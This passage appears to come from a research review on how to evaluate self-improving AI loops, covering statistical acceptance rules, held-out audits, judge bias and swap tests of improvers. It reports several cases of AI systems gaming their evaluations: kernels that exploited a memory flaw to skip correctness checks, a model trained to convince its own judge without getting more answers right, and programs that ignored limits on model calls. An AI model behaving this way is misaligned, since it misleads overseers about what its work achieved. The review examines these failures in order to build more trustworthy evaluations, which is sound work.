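A loop can also guard against luck at each step by accepting a change only if its higher score is unlikely to be due to chance. For tasks with a pass or fail result, the simplest method compares the candidate and the current system only on the tasks where their results differ. If the candidate were no better, it would win each of these with a probability of at most one half. It would then win at least 15 of 20 at most about 2% of the time, so a candidate that does this meets the usual 5% threshold.

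But a loop that tests eight candidates in each of 200 rounds makes 1,600 such comparisons. At a 5% threshold, it could accept up to 80 useless candidates. Dividing the 5% equally among all the comparisons, known as a Bonferroni correction, lowers the threshold to about 0.00003. A candidate would then have to win 19 of the 20 tasks, so the loop would reject many real improvements.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that even this correction is insufficient. It assumes that nobody used the evaluation tasks to design the candidates, but in a self-improving loop, later candidates respond to earlier results on the same tasks. The paper's rule, REUSE, lets the proposing model use separate development data freely, but from the evaluation tasks the model learns only which candidate, if any, the loop accepted.

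With K candidates per round, there are only K + 1 possible outcomes each time, so it is possible to count every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. For any one sequence, the next candidates would be the same whatever the evaluation tasks were, which makes an ordinary test valid. REUSE then divides the permitted error α among all the comparisons in all possible sequences. In round t, after p accepted changes, each comparison gets

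δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways in which p acceptances could fall among the earlier rounds. With α = 0.05 and eight candidates, δ is 0.0016 in the first round and about 0.0000001 in the tenth after one acceptance. Part of δ goes to the test and the rest to a lower bound on the size of the gain. If the assumptions hold, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change in the whole run is a real improvement.

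Sun and colleagues tried the rule on a program that classifies forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the researchers ran each method 30 times. They counted a promotion (an accepted change) as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples. The table gives the results with 2,000 evaluation examples.

| Acceptance rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain on separate data |
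|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in the round, if above the current system's | 13.0 | 75 (19%) | 7.04 points |
| Population search modeled on AlphaEvolve | 14.3 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 points |
| Separate test of each candidate at 5% | 6.4 | 4 (2%) | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE made no false promotions, but it made only about 96 promotions, so the results are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The ordinary 5% test already removed most of the false promotions. The first rule, which ignored noise, ended with the same accuracy as REUSE, so false promotions did little harm to the final product on this task. They still matter to anyone who wants to know which changes helped, or who treats the number of accepted changes as evidence of progress.

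REUSE's large lead over the Bonferroni correction is harder to explain. With eight candidates per round, REUSE is stricter than Bonferroni after its first promotion, so it should accept fewer changes. Sun and colleagues also let a loop choose one candidate on development data and test only that one, which makes K equal to 1 and loosens the early thresholds considerably. This option may account for some of the difference.

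REUSE also needs many evaluation tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a candidate solves ten that the current system fails without losing any. The chance of winning all ten by luck is 1/1,024, or 0.00098. If half of δ goes to the test, the threshold for eight candidates in the first round is 0.00078, so REUSE would reject this ten-point gain. Staged testing and a final test on unseen tasks are more practical for a benchmark of this size.

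### Planning the runs

Researchers can settle most of these questions through preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before the first run. The plan should fix the number of runs, the budget for each, the stopping rule, the final test, the quantity to estimate and which version of the system the team will report. On RSIBench-Data, a benchmark for agents that improve training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended on a worse attempt. A team that chose between the best and last versions after seeing the test results could therefore pick the one that scored higher by chance. If the plan has to change, the report can describe the change and explain why.

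Five full runs are a reasonable minimum for a claim about a loop. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 1.2 standard deviations to either side with five runs, compared with 2.5 for three and 9 for two. Five gains in five runs are also fairly convincing alone, because a loop with an even chance of a gain or a loss would produce that result only 1 time in 32. The control needs as many runs as the loop, and both should start from the same system in each comparison.

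For the final test of a noisy agent, Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 question attempts and a 95% interval. With 300 independent attempts and an accuracy near 50%, the interval is roughly ±6 points. Ten attempts at each of 30 questions measure the agent's randomness on those questions well, but leave more uncertainty about how it would do on others than one attempt at each of 300 questions. Where possible, adding questions is better than adding repetitions.

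Sometimes a team can do only one run, for instance because it involves training a large model. The team should then claim only that this loop produced this system once. Testing the initial and final systems equally often on unseen tasks can still show that the final one is better. The team can also estimate how much selection might have contributed to the development gain by testing the initial system ten times on the development tasks and multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by m(N + 1). If the standard deviation is 2 points and the loop scored 99 candidates, selection alone could account for about 5 points. A development gain of 4 points would then be weak evidence of improvement, while a gain of 15 would be hard to attribute to selection alone.

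Another option is to split the budget into four shorter runs. These would show whether the early gains recur, but could miss improvements that appear only late in a long run. Repeating the whole loop with a smaller model avoids that problem, but doesn't show whether the larger model would behave the same way.

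## Checking on unseen tasks with an independent grader

Repeated runs average out luck, but they cannot correct a test that errs in the same direction every time. If a loop has adapted to the test tasks, or if the grader rewards the same mistakes as the score that guided the search, five runs will all give the same inflated result. Chen and colleagues therefore require an audit to use held-out tasks and a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the development judge, which is whatever supplies the development score. An audit can easily meet only one of these requirements, for instance if a team writes new questions but grades the answers with the same language model it used during development.

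### From new test images to new kinds of data

Zoph and Le kept their test images out of the search, so their test was independent in a narrow sense. But testing on held-out CIFAR-10 images doesn't measure whether a method works on other data, and researchers had been tuning their methods on CIFAR-10 for years.

Some architectures did transfer to other datasets. *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* gives the example of NASNet, whose developers used a cell designed on a small dataset to build networks for ImageNet, a much larger one. But both datasets consist of photographs, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

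*NAS-Bench-360* (Tu, Khodak and colleagues, 2021) tested search methods on ten tasks, including recognizing hand gestures from muscle signals and heart disease from electrocardiograms. Each method ran a new search on each task, so the experiment tested the methods rather than finished architectures. The baseline was a Wide ResNet, an ordinary image network, first with default settings and then tuned with as much compute as a version of DARTS used. The table gives the errors on five tasks (lower is better).

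| Task | Wide ResNet, default | Wide ResNet, tuned | DARTS version | Expert design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 23.35% | 23.39% | 24.02% | 19.39% |
| Photographs projected onto a sphere | 85.77% | 75.46% | 48.23% | 67.41% |
| Fluid flow | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Distances within proteins | 3.84 | 3.84 | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| Cosmic rays in telescope images | 0.245 | 0.251 | 0.229 | 0.127 |

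DARTS had a median improvement of 14.6% over the default Wide ResNet across all ten tasks, compared with 0.1% for the tuned Wide ResNet, so tuning alone does not explain its advantage. Other methods did not transfer. DenseNAS had the same median rank as random selection from its own search space. Auto-DeepLab, which its developers designed to label every pixel of an image, made errors about twice as large as the default Wide ResNet's on the cosmic-ray task. A user could not have known from CIFAR-10 results which of these methods to trust.

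The *Previously Unseen* datasets mentioned earlier came from contests in which contestants submitted search programs and the organizers ran them on datasets the contestants had never seen. In one dataset, each 24 × 24 image encodes four six-letter words, and the task is to identify their language. No word in the training data appears in the test data. The organizers also chose image sizes and numbers of examples similar to those of familiar datasets, to make guessing harder.

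Such datasets gradually stop being unseen once they are published. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports results for LLM agents on seven of the eight. The full system had the lowest error on three, including 0.49% on the language task, compared with 2.08% for the best earlier method. But the paper copied its baseline figures from earlier papers, so differences in training may have contributed to the gaps. The datasets had also been public since 2024, so an LLM could have learned about them in training.

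### How much harm reuse does

Even if nobody trains on a public test set, choosing whatever scores well on it can gradually fit a system to that test's particular examples. In theory, the effect can be large. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and submitters see only their total scores. Someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers, reverses every set that scored below half, and takes a majority vote on each question. The vote will score about 60% on this test, even though it would score only about 50% on any other.

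Chen and colleagues cite studies of ImageNet and of contests on the website Kaggle that found less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory predicts. This is probably partly because researchers submit sensible models instead of trying to extract the answers. Similar models also tend to fail on the same examples, which reduces the benefit of picking the luckiest one. A familiar test set can therefore remain useful for comparing ordinary models. The larger problem in architecture search was probably that researchers had tuned whole methods for one kind of data.

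Self-improving loops deserve less trust because they make many more choices and can adapt to every score they receive. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which evolves harnesses for coding agents, raised accuracy on its 60 development tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. The resulting harness also improved accuracy on two held-out benchmarks, but by much less, 10.0 and 13.3 points. These gains are not strictly comparable because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. A harness from a competing method lost 3.4 points on one of the two held-out benchmarks.

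Of the 90 studies in the census, 26 report development and audit scores in a form that could reveal a disagreement, and 22 of these report one. This proportion is not a failure rate, because some of the disagreements concern a baseline or a rejected candidate, and researchers who find a disagreement have more reason to publish both scores. The disagreements do mean that a development score without an audit is weak evidence, even when it rises steadily.

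### When the grader shares the judge's errors

New tasks do not help if the grader has the same blind spots as the development judge. Chen and colleagues divide the judge's error into random noise and a systematic bias b, such as a preference for long or plausible answers. The audit grader shares a fraction λ of that bias. If λ is 0, its errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, and if λ is 1, it has the same bias. Provided that the rest of the audit's error averages zero, the expected result is

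audited gain − true gain = λ × (b_final − b_initial)

A judge's bias distorts the measured gain only if it differs between the original system and the modified one. A judge that gives every system ten points too many still measures the gain correctly. But a self-improvement loop keeps whatever the judge scores highly, so it tends to find changes that increase the bias.

Suppose an agent writes technical reports, and a loop raises their true quality from 50 to 54 points. The development judge overrates the initial version by 5 points and the final one by 25.

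| Grader | λ | Initial score | Final score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development judge | 1 | 55 | 79 | 24 |
| Second model with half the bias | 0.5 | 52.5 | 66.5 | 14 |
| Grader with unrelated errors | 0 | 50 | 54 | 4 |

The second model overstates the gain by 0.5 × (25 − 5), or 10 points. If the reports had become 4 points worse, the second model would still have shown a gain of 6 points.

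A judge from another company can still have a high λ, because different models can share a bias. Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to that bias, such as a test that runs the code, a set of known answers or a panel of experts with measured agreement.

### A model that learned to convince its own judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used known answers to measure this kind of bias. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved grade-school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and the ones it rejected less likely. A hidden check compared the final answers with the solutions but had no influence on training.

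The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy then rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth hardly changed. The inflated acceptance rate therefore came from rewarding answers the judge accepted, not from the training method.

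Zhou also had other models grade the answers. The last column of the table below applies Chen and colleagues' formula to the results, taking accuracy as 21% before training and 20% after.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.8 |
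| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.3 |
| Three model families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% | 0.4 |

All the judges became more lenient toward wrong answers, including those that had taken no part in the training. Judges from other model families shared less of this bias than the larger Qwen models did. When three families had to agree, more than half of the wrong answers still passed.

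Training also made the judge worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Before training, Qwen3-4B accepted correct answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and afterwards only 6 points more often. A team that validates a judge only on the initial system's answers could therefore miss the problem, so the validation has to include answers from the final system.

When the judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers instead of 72%. Merely telling it to recompute the answer had not been enough. This method requires answers that can be checked for a match, so it would not work for an essay.

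The headline result is close to a worst case. Zhou had the model answer without showing its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. This left room for a large gap between acceptance and accuracy, because the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 76% to 88% and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The danger is greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where improvement would be most valuable.

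### Speedups that depended on a flaw in the test

A test that runs code avoids a language model's biases, but it can have gaps that a search will find. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses LLMs and evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that run operations on a GPU. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard software library (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

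The technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gave more modest figures for a typical task. The median speedup was 1.34 across 250 tasks. The report's more prominent figure, 1.52, left out the 64 tasks on which the new kernel failed or was slower than PyTorch.

Outsiders tried and failed to verify the large speedups. Within days, Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana AI had used, describes a common exploit of this type. A kernel that does nothing runs extremely fast, and it can pass if the checking program reads its output from memory that still holds the correct result.

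The company apologized, strengthened its tests and revised its paper. The revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an updated system's results on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when the team excluded tasks with known flaws. Some kernels that exploited those flaws had shown false speedups of 50 to 120. The old benchmark had also tested each kernel on only one configuration of inputs, so the team built a new one with several. On that benchmark, the system still made some operations up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, though this was far below the speedups the company first claimed.

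Flawed results can also create work for later researchers. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its kernels with those in Sakana AI's public archive. For each of 59 problems, the researchers had to check the fastest supposedly correct kernel for exploits and, if they found one, reject the kernel and check the next fastest.

A grader that works for one model may fail with another that cheats more often. Suppose an agent cheats on half its runs and solves 40% of the tasks in the other half honestly. If the grader passes every cheat, the agent's score is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 100%, or 70%. Anyone who puts a new model into an existing loop should therefore test the grader again, because part of an apparent gain could come from more frequent cheating.

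### When a claim needs expert judgment

Executable checks are enough when a claim essentially means that the result passes them. For example, a faster kernel has to give correct outputs in less time, and a program can test both on inputs that weren't used in the search. Executable checks are not enough for judging whether a paper answers an interesting question convincingly, because no program can decide that.

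*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used experts to grade work of this kind. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when data in tables has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional GPU time to write a paper on each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions. The agents could not have copied the original findings because these were not yet public.

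The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves, including repairing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. The experts found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable but rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after small or artificial tests and then presented the failures as general findings. One expert objected that a few unsuccessful signals did not rule out a useful one. A benchmark that scored only working code would have missed this problem.

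AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to 15 rounds of revision, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. These reviews do not show that AI can replace the experts, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One outside AI reviewing tool had also recommended accepting early drafts.

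Two papers are a small sample, and the experts knew that AI had written them. The experts had also spent months on their own answers and were coauthors of the study, and some of the study's leaders publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These are good reasons to repeat the experiment, especially since stronger models are now available. But a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had most of the same problems. The AI reviewers also made similar criticisms, so prejudice alone is unlikely to explain the rejections.

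Blind peer review avoids some of these biases but adds a lot of noise. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a leading conference gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The right grader depends on the claim, and even experts can be biased. Zhou cites research in which people sometimes preferred convincing answers to correct ones, and models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters.

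| Claim | Suitable grader | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A program runs faster | Hidden inputs and timing code that the agent cannot change | Unknown exploits; a slow baseline |
| More answers are correct | Hidden answer key | Answers in the model's training data |
| A proof is valid | Proof-checking program | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Written reports are better | Experts who do not know which version wrote them | Preference for convincing writing |
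| A research question has an answer | Experts who know the question well | Few cases; attachment to their own approach |

Expert time is expensive, and model judges are common where no executable check exists. Of the 25 studies in the census that included open-ended tasks, only one relied on human raters alone. Fifteen combined several types of grader, four used only a model judge, and five had no audit.

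Experts can also correct a model judge's scores by grading a sample of reports. In the earlier example, the second model's scores showed a gain of 14 points. Suppose experts grade 100 reports from each version and find that the model scored the initial version 2.5 points too high and the final one 12.5 points too high. Subtracting these errors gives the true gain of 4 points. But if the model's error varies between reports with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correction has a standard error of 20 × √(2/100), or 2.8 points, so the gain could still be due to chance. With 400 reports from each version, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points, small enough to distinguish a 4-point gain from none.

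## Testing whether the improver itself got better

An independent audit on unseen tasks can show that a loop produced a better system, but not that the loop got better at making improvements, even if researchers repeat the audit after every round. By the later rounds, both the improver and the system it works on have changed, and either change could have made the gains larger or smaller. To separate the two effects, researchers need an experiment in which only the improver differs.

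### Why a run's own scores are not enough

Chen and colleagues give an example with two versions of a system, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 on average when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. B might contain good code that a single bug keeps from running. If a loop works on A in an early round and on B in a later one, its gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8 even though the improver is no better. Someone watching the scores would conclude that the improver had become eight times as effective.

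An evaluator can also miss a real improvement in the improver. In the invented figures below, the late improver is better than the early one from either starting point, but the late system has less room to improve.

| Improver | Gain from the early system | Gain from the late system |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 points | 1 point |
| Late | 8 points | 3 points |

An ordinary run would include only the early improver's 5-point gain on the early system and the late improver's 3-point gain on the late system. The loop would seem to be running out of ways to improve the system, even though its improver had become better.

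Chen and colleagues prove that more runs of the same kind don't solve the problem. If the state of the system always determines which improver works on it, any set of results has at least two explanations. Either the improver matters, or the gain depends only on the system and every improver would have done equally well. Both explanations predict the same scores for these runs, because no run tests the same state with a different improver.

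The proof assumes that researchers could in principle detach the improver and combine it with any version of the system, and that they know nothing else about how improvers and systems interact. It also assumes that the system determines the improver, which may not hold in real loops. For example, random edits might leave two runs with identical systems but different improvers, and comparing those runs would be informative. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted edits comes close to meeting this assumption. The result limits what anyone can infer from such a loop's scores, but it is not evidence that improvers fail to get better.

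### How to run a swap test

A swap test supplies the missing combinations:

1. Save an earlier and a later improver, including the code, prompts, memory and model that each uses, and let neither change during the test.
2. Choose the starting systems before seeing any results, and give both improvers identical copies.
3. Give both the same budget in a named resource, such as tokens or GPU-hours, and enforce it with code that neither can edit.
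4. Let each improver produce a successor from each starting system.
5. Test all the successors on held-out tasks with an independent grader.
6. Repeat with new random seeds, and report the average difference between the improvers with a confidence interval.

It is not enough for the starting systems to have equal scores, as A and B show. The later improver must also not start with part of the answer. Chen and colleagues rejected one comparison, from a system called SwarmRSI, because the research notes it carried over to new tasks contained parts of solutions.

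The result can depend on which system the improver starts from. A late improver may have adapted to late systems and do worse on early ones, so a test from one system supports a claim about that system only. A broader claim needs an average over a stated set of starting systems. A test of one round measures only the immediate gain, while a test of several rounds also shows whether the improver leaves code that is easy to build on.

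### Comparing an evolving loop with a frozen one

Researchers more often compare an evolving loop, whose improver can change, with a loop that keeps its initial improver. The two loops soon work on different systems, so the comparison can mislead in either direction. Suppose an early change to the improver leads the evolving loop to reorganize its system's code in a way that lets any improver make fast progress. That loop would win even if its final improver were no better than the initial one from the same starting point. The comparison can also miss a real improvement in the improver, for instance if both loops end near the maximum score.

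### Swap tests of STOP and MetaRSI

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that suits the swap test well because its improver is a separate program. The initial, simple improver takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is also code, it can be run on itself. When it is, its score is the average quality of the solutions it produces on practice tasks.

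In the main experiment, the solutions had to learn to predict whether a secret subset of the digits in a ten-digit binary string contained an odd number of ones. Some of the training examples had the wrong label. Zelikman and colleagues gave the improver from each round the same initial solution and tested the results on 50 new instances of the problem. With GPT-4, average performance over five runs rose during the first few rounds, but with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model, it fell. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced an improvement of at least 3%.

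Some of GPT-3.5's failures illustrate why skill at a task and skill at improving can differ. One of its strategies randomly replaced text in a small share of lines, which did little harm to a short task solution but damaged the improver's longer code.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better GPT-4 improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five new tasks without further changes.

| Task | Initial solution | Seed improver | Improved improver |
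|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying sets of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The hidden-rule task without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

This is good evidence that the improver got better at more than its original task, since none of the new tasks influenced its development. But Zelikman and colleagues picked a successful improver, so the table shows what a good run can produce rather than a typical one. They also don't call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

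STOP also shows why a swap test needs a budget that the improver can't bypass. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, programs that ignored the limits scored better, and the loop selected them. A swap test with a loosely enforced budget could therefore mistake an improver that makes more model calls for one that works better.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a swap test on a more elaborate system. MetaRSI can improve a model by generating training data, editing its harness or training its weights, and a scheduler decides what to do next. After each complete cycle, or "term", a meta-agent that stays fixed revises the scheduler's instructions.

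After the first term, Tan and colleagues gave the same system to the original improver and the updated one, with equal budgets. Averaged over five seeds, the original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. If the seeds form five matched pairs, this 2.3-point difference is distinguishable from zero only if the standard deviation of the paired differences is below about 1.9 points. The budgets also exclude the resources used for the update, which Tan and colleagues record separately. The result still suggests that the improver itself got better, because both versions started from the same system.

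Few other groups have run such a test, and the one for AIDE² was inconclusive. MASS, a system in which one model serves as agent, evaluator and optimizer, had a favorable result. But Chen and colleagues point out that its gains were in scores given by model judges, while its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. A swap test can isolate the improver and still produce a wrong result if its grader is biased.

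### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for practical AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark tests instead. The system starts with one coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, usually one with a high score. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The modified agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

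After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain almost a third smaller than on those 50 tasks.

Two ablations ended with lower scores on both benchmarks. In one, the initial agent made all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made further progress harder. The results suggest that both self-modification and the archive helped over a whole run.

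The two ablations don't show that the evolved agents were better improvers. In the first, the initial agent may have slowed down because it was less skilled, or because it had reached code that was hard to improve. Luck could also have contributed. The published history of the SWE-bench agents follows a single run, which took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model calls. Running the full system and both ablations five times each would take about 30 weeks if every run took that long and they ran one after another.

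Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, made a stronger claim in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. It argued that because modifying an agent is a coding task, better scores on coding tasks mean that the system has also "gotten better at improving itself". This is plausible for some changes, since an agent with a better tool for editing files can also use it on its own files. But a benchmark task comes with a description of the problem, whereas an agent improving itself also has to decide what to change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the link between skill at coding and skill at self-improvement as an assumption. A swap test could check this assumption by having the initial agent and the best evolved agent each modify copies of a third agent.

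### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a weak correlation between an agent's score and the best score that any of its descendants later reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, a similar system, it was 0.44 and 0.27.

The researchers proposed choosing agents by their "clade-metaproductivity" instead. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and the measure is the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends. The search can't know this in advance, so it uses an estimate:

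estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent X passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 8 and 10. Pooling the three results gives X an estimate of 30/60, or 50%. If agent Y passes 9 but its children pass 14 and 16, its estimate is 39/60, or 65%. A search based only on the agents' own scores would tend to build on X, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would more often build on Y.

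This estimate's correlation with the descendants' best score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left the best descendant's branch out of the estimate to avoid a circular result. The estimate still draws on many more test results than one agent's score does, which probably explains part of its advantage.

The benefit for the final agents was less certain. Both methods started from the same agent and had 800 task attempts each. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used much less computation, 517 CPU-hours compared with 1,231, although some of this saving came from running tasks in parallel more efficiently.

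A clade's success, too, depends on more than the ancestor's skill at editing, including how easy the ancestor's code is to improve and the skill of the descendants that make the later edits. The measure is useful for deciding which agent to develop further, but two agents with the same value could differ greatly as improvers.

### Moving an improver to a new task

The argument that better coding makes a better improver only applies to coding agents. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for instance, wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore extended the Darwin Gödel Machine with a separate improver. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can modify both agents.

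The researchers let hyperagents evolve on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred hyperagents were effective at producing better graders. Chen and colleagues did not count this as a swap test because the task agent had moved with the meta agent, so the transferred hyperagents could have had a better starting system as well as a better improver.

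A version of *Hyperagents* dated November 3, 2026, after the search for the census had ended, addresses this objection. In an ablation, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that the transferred meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit and the task agent for very little. This makes sense because the meta agents had acquired generally useful habits, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance. The result is strong evidence that the improver itself got better, provided the meta agents being compared had identical starting systems and equal budgets. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement.

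### What compounding would require

A single swap test compares only two improvers. To show that improver gains grow, researchers would need to test a series of improvers from the same starting systems, over a number of generations they state in advance. The table gives invented results for two loops.

| Improver | Loop 1: gain from the fixed starting systems | Loop 2: gain from the fixed starting systems |
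|---|---|---|
| Initial | 4 points | 4 points |
| First revision | 6 points | 5 points |
| Second revision | 7 points | 7 points |
| Third revision | 7.5 points | 10 points |

The improver gets better with every revision in both loops, but its gains shrink from 2 points to 1 to 0.5 in loop 1 and grow from 1 to 2 to 3 in loop 2, so only loop 2 shows compounding. However, if loop 2's three revisions cost $1,000, $3,000 and $9,000, the improvement per $1,000 falls from 1 point to 0.67 to 0.33, and rising spending rather than compounding would explain the acceleration.

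In STOP, Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself, and a loop's gains can compound only if it keeps producing better improvers.

Economists who study innovation also divide progress by research effort. In their models, earlier discoveries can make research easier by providing better tools, or harder by using up the easy ideas. Both could happen in a self-improving loop. Suppose each new improver is 20% more effective, but each improvement takes 30% more effort than the last. With constant research effort, the gain per generation would shrink by about 8%, since 1.2/1.3 is about 0.92. A swap test from fixed starting systems would detect the 20% increase in effectiveness but not the 30% increase in required effort, so predicting whether progress will speed up also requires measuring how hard the latest system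 is to improve.

MetaRSI provides the closest evidence so far. Tan and colleagues ran the process for five terms, with the same improvement budget in each. The total gain was 26.2 points with updates to the improver and 20.7 without them, and the gap widened every term. But the gain per term shrank in both cases, falling to 1.5 points or less by the fourth term without updates and by the fifth with them. Updating the improver therefore delayed this drop by about one term.

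The widening gap is not evidence of compounding. If the two sequences shared their first term, the gap was 2.3 points after the second term and 5.5 after the fifth, so the last three terms added an average of about 1.1 points each, less than half of what the second added. After the second term, the improvers were also working on different systems, so the later figures compare an evolving loop with a frozen one and are not repeated swap tests.

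The shrinking gains don't rule out compounding in the improver either, because a benchmark score can't rise above 100% and the remaining tasks are usually the hardest. A better measure would be the cost of bringing the same starting system to the same target score. If successive improvers needed $1,000, $800 and $500 to do this, the saving over the previous improver would have grown from 20% to almost 38%, and the limit on scores would not have hidden that growth. Evaluators would still have to subtract the cost of developing each improver from those savings.

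## Judging whether AI speeds up a company's own research

A swap test needs an improver that researchers can copy and rerun, which is impossible with a whole company. In any year when a company's AI models get better, the company also hires people, buys chips and learns new training methods. Isolating AI's effect on its research would require comparing it with the same company going through the same year without AI. No such comparison exists, so the evidence that AI has accelerated research is nearly always indirect.

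### What code and research shares measure

Anthropic's most quoted figures involve no comparison. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. In June, it had reported more than 80% for May, although its leaders were already publicly estimating 90% or more. The 80% figure covered only lines that the company had merged into its production code and could trace to Claude, while the leaders' estimate also included scripts and experimental code.

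Both figures measure who wrote the code, not how much time that saved or whether the code was worth writing. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have written nearly all machine code for decades, but that share doesn't show how fast software is improving now. A share also can't exceed 100%, so one that has reached 90% can rise by at most 10 percentage points, however much research speeds up.

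AI can also raise its share of the work by doing work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic did not save four years of labor, because it would not have spent four years on these fixes.

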